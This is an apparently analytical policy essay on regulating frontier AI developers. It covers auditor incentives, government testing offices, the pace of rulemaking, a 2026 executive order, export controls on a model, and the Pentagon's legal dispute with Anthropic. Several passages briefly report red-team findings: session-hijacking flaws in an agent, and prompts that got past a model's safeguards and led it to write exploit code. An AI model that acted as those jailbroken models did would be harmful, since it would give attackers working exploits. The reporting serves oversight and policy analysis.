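Repeating some of the tests would be more valuable. This is easier for AI than for pollution, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model the auditor examined, and a second team can run the same test on it months later. The second team would need scarce experts, but it could limit that need by repeating only one test in five and automating much of the work.

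Giving the auditor a right to publish would cost almost nothing. The contract could give the developer a week to point out factual errors and details that would help an attacker, and then let the auditor publish whether or not the developer agreed. The auditor would also need guaranteed access to the developer's next model. Otherwise the developer could punish a critical report by refusing that access, without breaking the contract.

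Liability for false reports is harder to get right. In the example at the start of this section, honesty costs the auditor $2 million. If a second team re-examines one audit in five and always spots a false report, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million to make lying unprofitable. A non-profit with 20 staff could not pay that, and might stop auditing rather than risk it. But if a public body assigned the auditor and a pool paid it, so that honesty cost it only $200,000 in lost goodwill, a penalty of just over $1 million would be enough. The law could reserve this penalty for auditors who lied or were reckless, since an honest team can easily miss something in a new kind of model.

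Auditors also need a standard to check companies against. Gadinis would have it written by a body modelled on the board that writes international accounting standards. That board became independent of the accounting industry in 2001, when its members gave up their jobs at accounting firms and were instead paid by a foundation they did not control. Since 2009, a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its decisions. Brundage and colleagues want an additional body, modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would have to hire from the same few hundred people, so at first it might do better to re-examine a few audits closely than to inspect every auditor each year.

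## Whether the state can regulate AI developers competently and fairly

A public regulator would have to hire from the few hundred people who audit frontier AI now, and the developers would be trying to hire them too. Critics also doubt that governments can write rules quickly enough, or that politicians will use power over AI companies only to make AI safer.

### What government testers can do

Three public offices test or supervise frontier models in the United States, Britain and the European Union.

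| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Up to $10 million from Congress for the 2026 budget year | £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff | More than 125 staff in 2025, for the whole AI Act |
| Pay | The ordinary federal scale stops just below $200,000 | Up to about £145,000 in advertised technical posts | The European Commission's standard scales |
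| Access to models | By agreement with each developer | By agreement with each developer | The law lets the Commission demand it |
| Power to stop a model | None of its own | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

Britain has the strongest testing team of the three but has given it no legal power over developers. The European Commission has that power, but its AI Office also has to handle the rest of the AI Act. Nguyen and colleagues point out that in the US, companies decide whether to give outsiders access, and they grant it under non-disclosure agreements, one release at a time.

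Even so, government testers have found faults that developers had missed. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's trial attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic redesigned part of its own safeguards after government testers found a way around them that a simple patch would not have fixed.

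The developers invited these tests and gave the testers unusually deep access, so the results show what public experts can do with a company's help. A regulator investigating an unwilling company would have a harder job.

Governments also know things that companies do not. A developer can't easily check whether its model gives correct advice on building a nuclear weapon, because the correct answers are classified. Anthropic therefore worked with the US nuclear security agency on a filter for dangerous nuclear questions.

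Pay is an obstacle to hiring experts, but a government could afford to raise it. A hundred engineers at $1 million a year, the benchmark Thomas uses, would cost $100 million a year, which is ten times CAISI's allotment but a tiny part of the federal budget. The British institute has also built its team on much lower salaries, so some experts will evidently accept less money for this work.

More money would not solve the problem of measuring how dangerous an AI model is. Nguyen and colleagues note that models soon reach the top score on many tests, and that testers often don't report how uncertain their results are. Private inspectors have the same problem, so it is a reason for caution about any regulator's verdicts, public or private.

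### How long rules take to write and change

| Rule | How long it took |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety policy, versions 3.0 to 3.4 | Four revisions in less than five months |
| A minor FINRA rule change | Takes effect when FINRA files it with the SEC |
| A major FINRA rule change | Often a few months |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | About nine months |
| California's SB 53 | About nine months from introduction to signature, and three more to take effect |
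| The EU AI Act | Three years and three months from proposal to entry into force, and two more years until the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models |

Companies can clearly make rules faster than industry bodies or governments, and the EU's AI Act is the usual example of slow lawmaking. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with no specific duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added those duties during the negotiations. Had the Act passed within a year, it would have been out of date almost immediately.

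The Act's later delays are harder to blame on legislators. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC, the private standards organisations, to write technical standards for high-risk AI by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties that depended on those standards, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. The frontier-model duties began on schedule in August 2025, but the code of practice explaining them came out ten weeks late, which left companies about three weeks to study it.

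Private bodies can also be slow. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing their Standards Authority by mid-September 2026 and still had not published any rules in early December. California passed a law in about nine months, partly because the law mostly required companies to do what they already did.

Recent Supreme Court decisions, discussed in *Governing AI Without Agencies*, have also slowed American agencies by making their rules easier to challenge. Until 2024, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but now they decide for themselves what the statute means. The article concludes that much of the regulation of AI in the near term will be self-regulation by industry. Congress could reduce court disputes by stating an agency's powers more clearly.

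A legislature can also leave the details out of the statute. The AI Act, for example, lets the Commission change the amount of computing that marks a model as a systemic risk without passing a new law. The slowness of legislation also has an advantage, because it makes a rule harder for a company to remove. Anthropic's board could drop the company's guarantee to hold back dangerous models on its own, but a legislature would have had to debate the change in public.

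A government can act quickly when it does not wait for a statute. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted a new model three days after its release.

### The June order and its unpublished framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order instructed officials to develop a classified test of hacking ability, and had the director of the National Security Agency decide which models were "covered frontier models".

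A developer could volunteer such a model for government testing for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners". Early access would let a partner such as a bank or power company repair its systems before attackers got the same tool. A draft from May allowed the government 90 days, while some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

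The details were to come in a voluntary framework within 60 days. The National Cyber Director's office sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reported that the companies asked, among other things, that the government not interfere with their comparisons of different versions of a model during development.

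The administration finished the framework on time but did not publish it. A White House official told Axios that just because documents were unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, Axios 2026). The official also said the administration was talking to many more companies than the original three. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered.

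Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it applied only to closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national-security risks, and defined neither term clearly. During the review, a developer would have to limit its employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge.

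Officials have a good reason to keep the hacking test secret, since attackers could use it to evaluate and improve their own models, but that reason does not apply to the procedure, the deadlines or the way to contest a decision. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework in September. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer close to the frontier might therefore plan a launch without knowing that its larger rivals had already prepared for a 30-day review.

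### The export controls on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while only selected partners could use Mythos 5. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from both, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

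Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could use certain prompts to get around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then found several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

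Anthropic had an interest in making the bypass look minor, but it also reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. If Anthropic was right, the government took a product away from all its users over abilities they could get elsewhere, because it had not yet compared Fable 5 with other models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* noted that Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

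The government's case is stronger when judged only by what it knew on 12 June. Fable 5 had the same abilities as a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general use. An outside team had just got past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody could be sure how much further a skilled attacker would get. A temporary stop while experts checked was a defensible precaution. Even the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a severe criticism from a progressive think tank, accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

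The think tank objects mainly to the effect on everyone else. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. No rule required OpenAI to comply, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did not want such requests to become permanent. In July it got approval to launch widely. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise called the system an involuntary licensing regime.

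### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited, among other uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the department asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

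On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He told the company that other suppliers would never hold a "veto power" over the department. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation normally meant for suppliers that might sabotage a system. He also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

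The department had a serious argument that it should make military decisions, because voters can hold an elected government responsible for how it fights a war but cannot do the same with a software supplier. Anthropic agreed that the department made those decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. The argument therefore supports ending the contract, but it does not justify making a company that produces office software for the army stop using Claude.

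Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, because, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief, the government had relied on two different statutes.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington DC |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | Trump's order, the ban on contractors and one supply-chain designation | A second designation, under a 2018 procurement law |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
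| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by two votes to one |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The government had conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than other AI models, and relied on its claim that it could not trust Anthropic. The judge did not believe that officials feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its models, and soon after the designation his department was still negotiating a contract.

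A majority of the appeals court, however, held that the department "had ample support" for finding that the continued use of Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The same court had refused to suspend the designation in April, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital technology (MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026)). The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case.

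The two rulings are less contradictory than they look, because a government can have good grounds for removing a supplier from its own systems and still break the law by punishing it elsewhere. Neither case concerned a safety rule, but both matter for AI regulation because they show an administration using existing powers against a developer that publicly disagreed with it. Even if Anthropic eventually wins both cases, other developers will remember them when deciding whether to criticise the government or refuse a request about a new model.

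### Agencies after Trump v. Slaughter

Congress used to protect some regulators from this kind of pressure by letting the president dismiss their leaders only for good cause. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving such a cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed these protections. The same day, the Court preserved the independence of the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates.

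Chief Justice John Roberts defended the result as democratic, writing that officials the president can dismiss "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). This has some force for AI, because one of the main arguments for public regulation is that unelected engineers should not decide how much risk is acceptable. But an election every four years is a weak check on a decision to delay one company's model and approve its rival's, especially if the public never hears the reasons.

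Because any new federal AI regulator would now answer to the White House, Gadinis prefers private auditors and Thomas relies on the board of a supervised self-regulatory organization.

But the ruling has limits. A president can dismiss an official for refusing to block a model, but the replacement must still follow the statute, and the company can still go to court. The ruling also doesn't give the president control over California's attorney general or the European Commission, and a developer that sells worldwide would still face regulators like these.

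### When the industry controls its regulator

The best-known account of the opposite danger is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can do things that a company cannot do for itself, such as keeping competitors out of its market. In return, an industry can offer politicians the votes and money they need.

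The industry usually wins because each company has more at stake than each customer. Suppose a rule is worth $20 million a year to each of five companies and costs 100 million customers $2 each. The companies gain $100 million and the customers lose $200 million, but each company will pay lobbyists to get the rule, while hardly any customer will spend time opposing it to save $2. Stigler found a similar pattern in American limits on the weight of trucks in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers used more of them, and to set lower limits where trucks competed more directly with the railways.

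Stigler's argument does not show that every regulator serves its industry. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss ask anyone alleging capture to prove that a rule departs from the public interest and that the industry worked to bring this about. By that standard, the evidence from the June framework is mixed. Three leading companies edited a draft that their smaller competitors could not read, and capture might begin this way. But the framework reportedly exempts open models, including those that compete with the three companies' products. The government also disabled Anthropic's best model three days after its launch, which a captured government would hardly have done. The American events of 2026 are much better evidence of political control than of capture.

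Companies are more likely to capture an industry body than a government agency, because they already own the industry body. An American agency usually has to publish its proposed rules, answer comments and defend its decisions in court, and Congress can question its officials. A private body faces none of these checks unless its founders adopt them or a law requires them.

But a captured agency can do more harm than an industry body can. If the Standards Authority withheld its certificate from a new competitor without good reason, the competitor could still sell its model and could sue the Authority's members under antitrust law. If a captured agency refused the same company a licence, selling the model would be illegal, and antitrust law would offer little help. Capture is therefore a stronger reason to limit what an agency can forbid than to leave regulation to the companies.

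Protecting a regulator from political control can make it more vulnerable to industry influence, and vice versa. A board that the president cannot dismiss may depend more on the companies that fund it. An agency under the president's control can more easily resist those companies, but it can also more easily punish them.

### Faults that a statute could fix

Most of the faults in the government's conduct in 2026 came from acting without a statute written for the purpose. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Secretary of Commerce could have suspended Fable 5 for 45 days, longer than the 18 days the export controls lasted, but Anthropic could have made the government justify the suspension at a hearing. The government would probably have struggled to justify it if weaker models could do the same things as Fable 5.

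A statute would also help a company that wants to refuse a government request. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required approval for new models without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt. But when a company gives in to an informal request, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.6, there is no requirement for the courts to block. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the government restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure and review by the courts.

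The informal system may still have produced a useful classified test. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the test is the foundation a workable compulsory system would need, because it could measure when a model had become dangerous.

A statute would not make experts easier to find or stop a president from replacing the people who apply it. It could also give the government more leverage over developers. The free-market James Madison Institute warns that if developers need officials' approval to earn revenue, officials can demand concessions unrelated to safety, including limits on speech. Officials may be able to apply this pressure without refusing a licence, just by leaving an application unanswered, if a month's delay costs the developer $300 million.

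An emergency power to suspend models gives officials less leverage of this kind, because they have to act and give reasons, but it may come too late to prevent irreversible harm. Congress could instead require approval before release and set a deadline after which a model is approved automatically. That would stop officials from using delay as a threat, but an agency with too few testers would let dangerous models through when it ran out of time.
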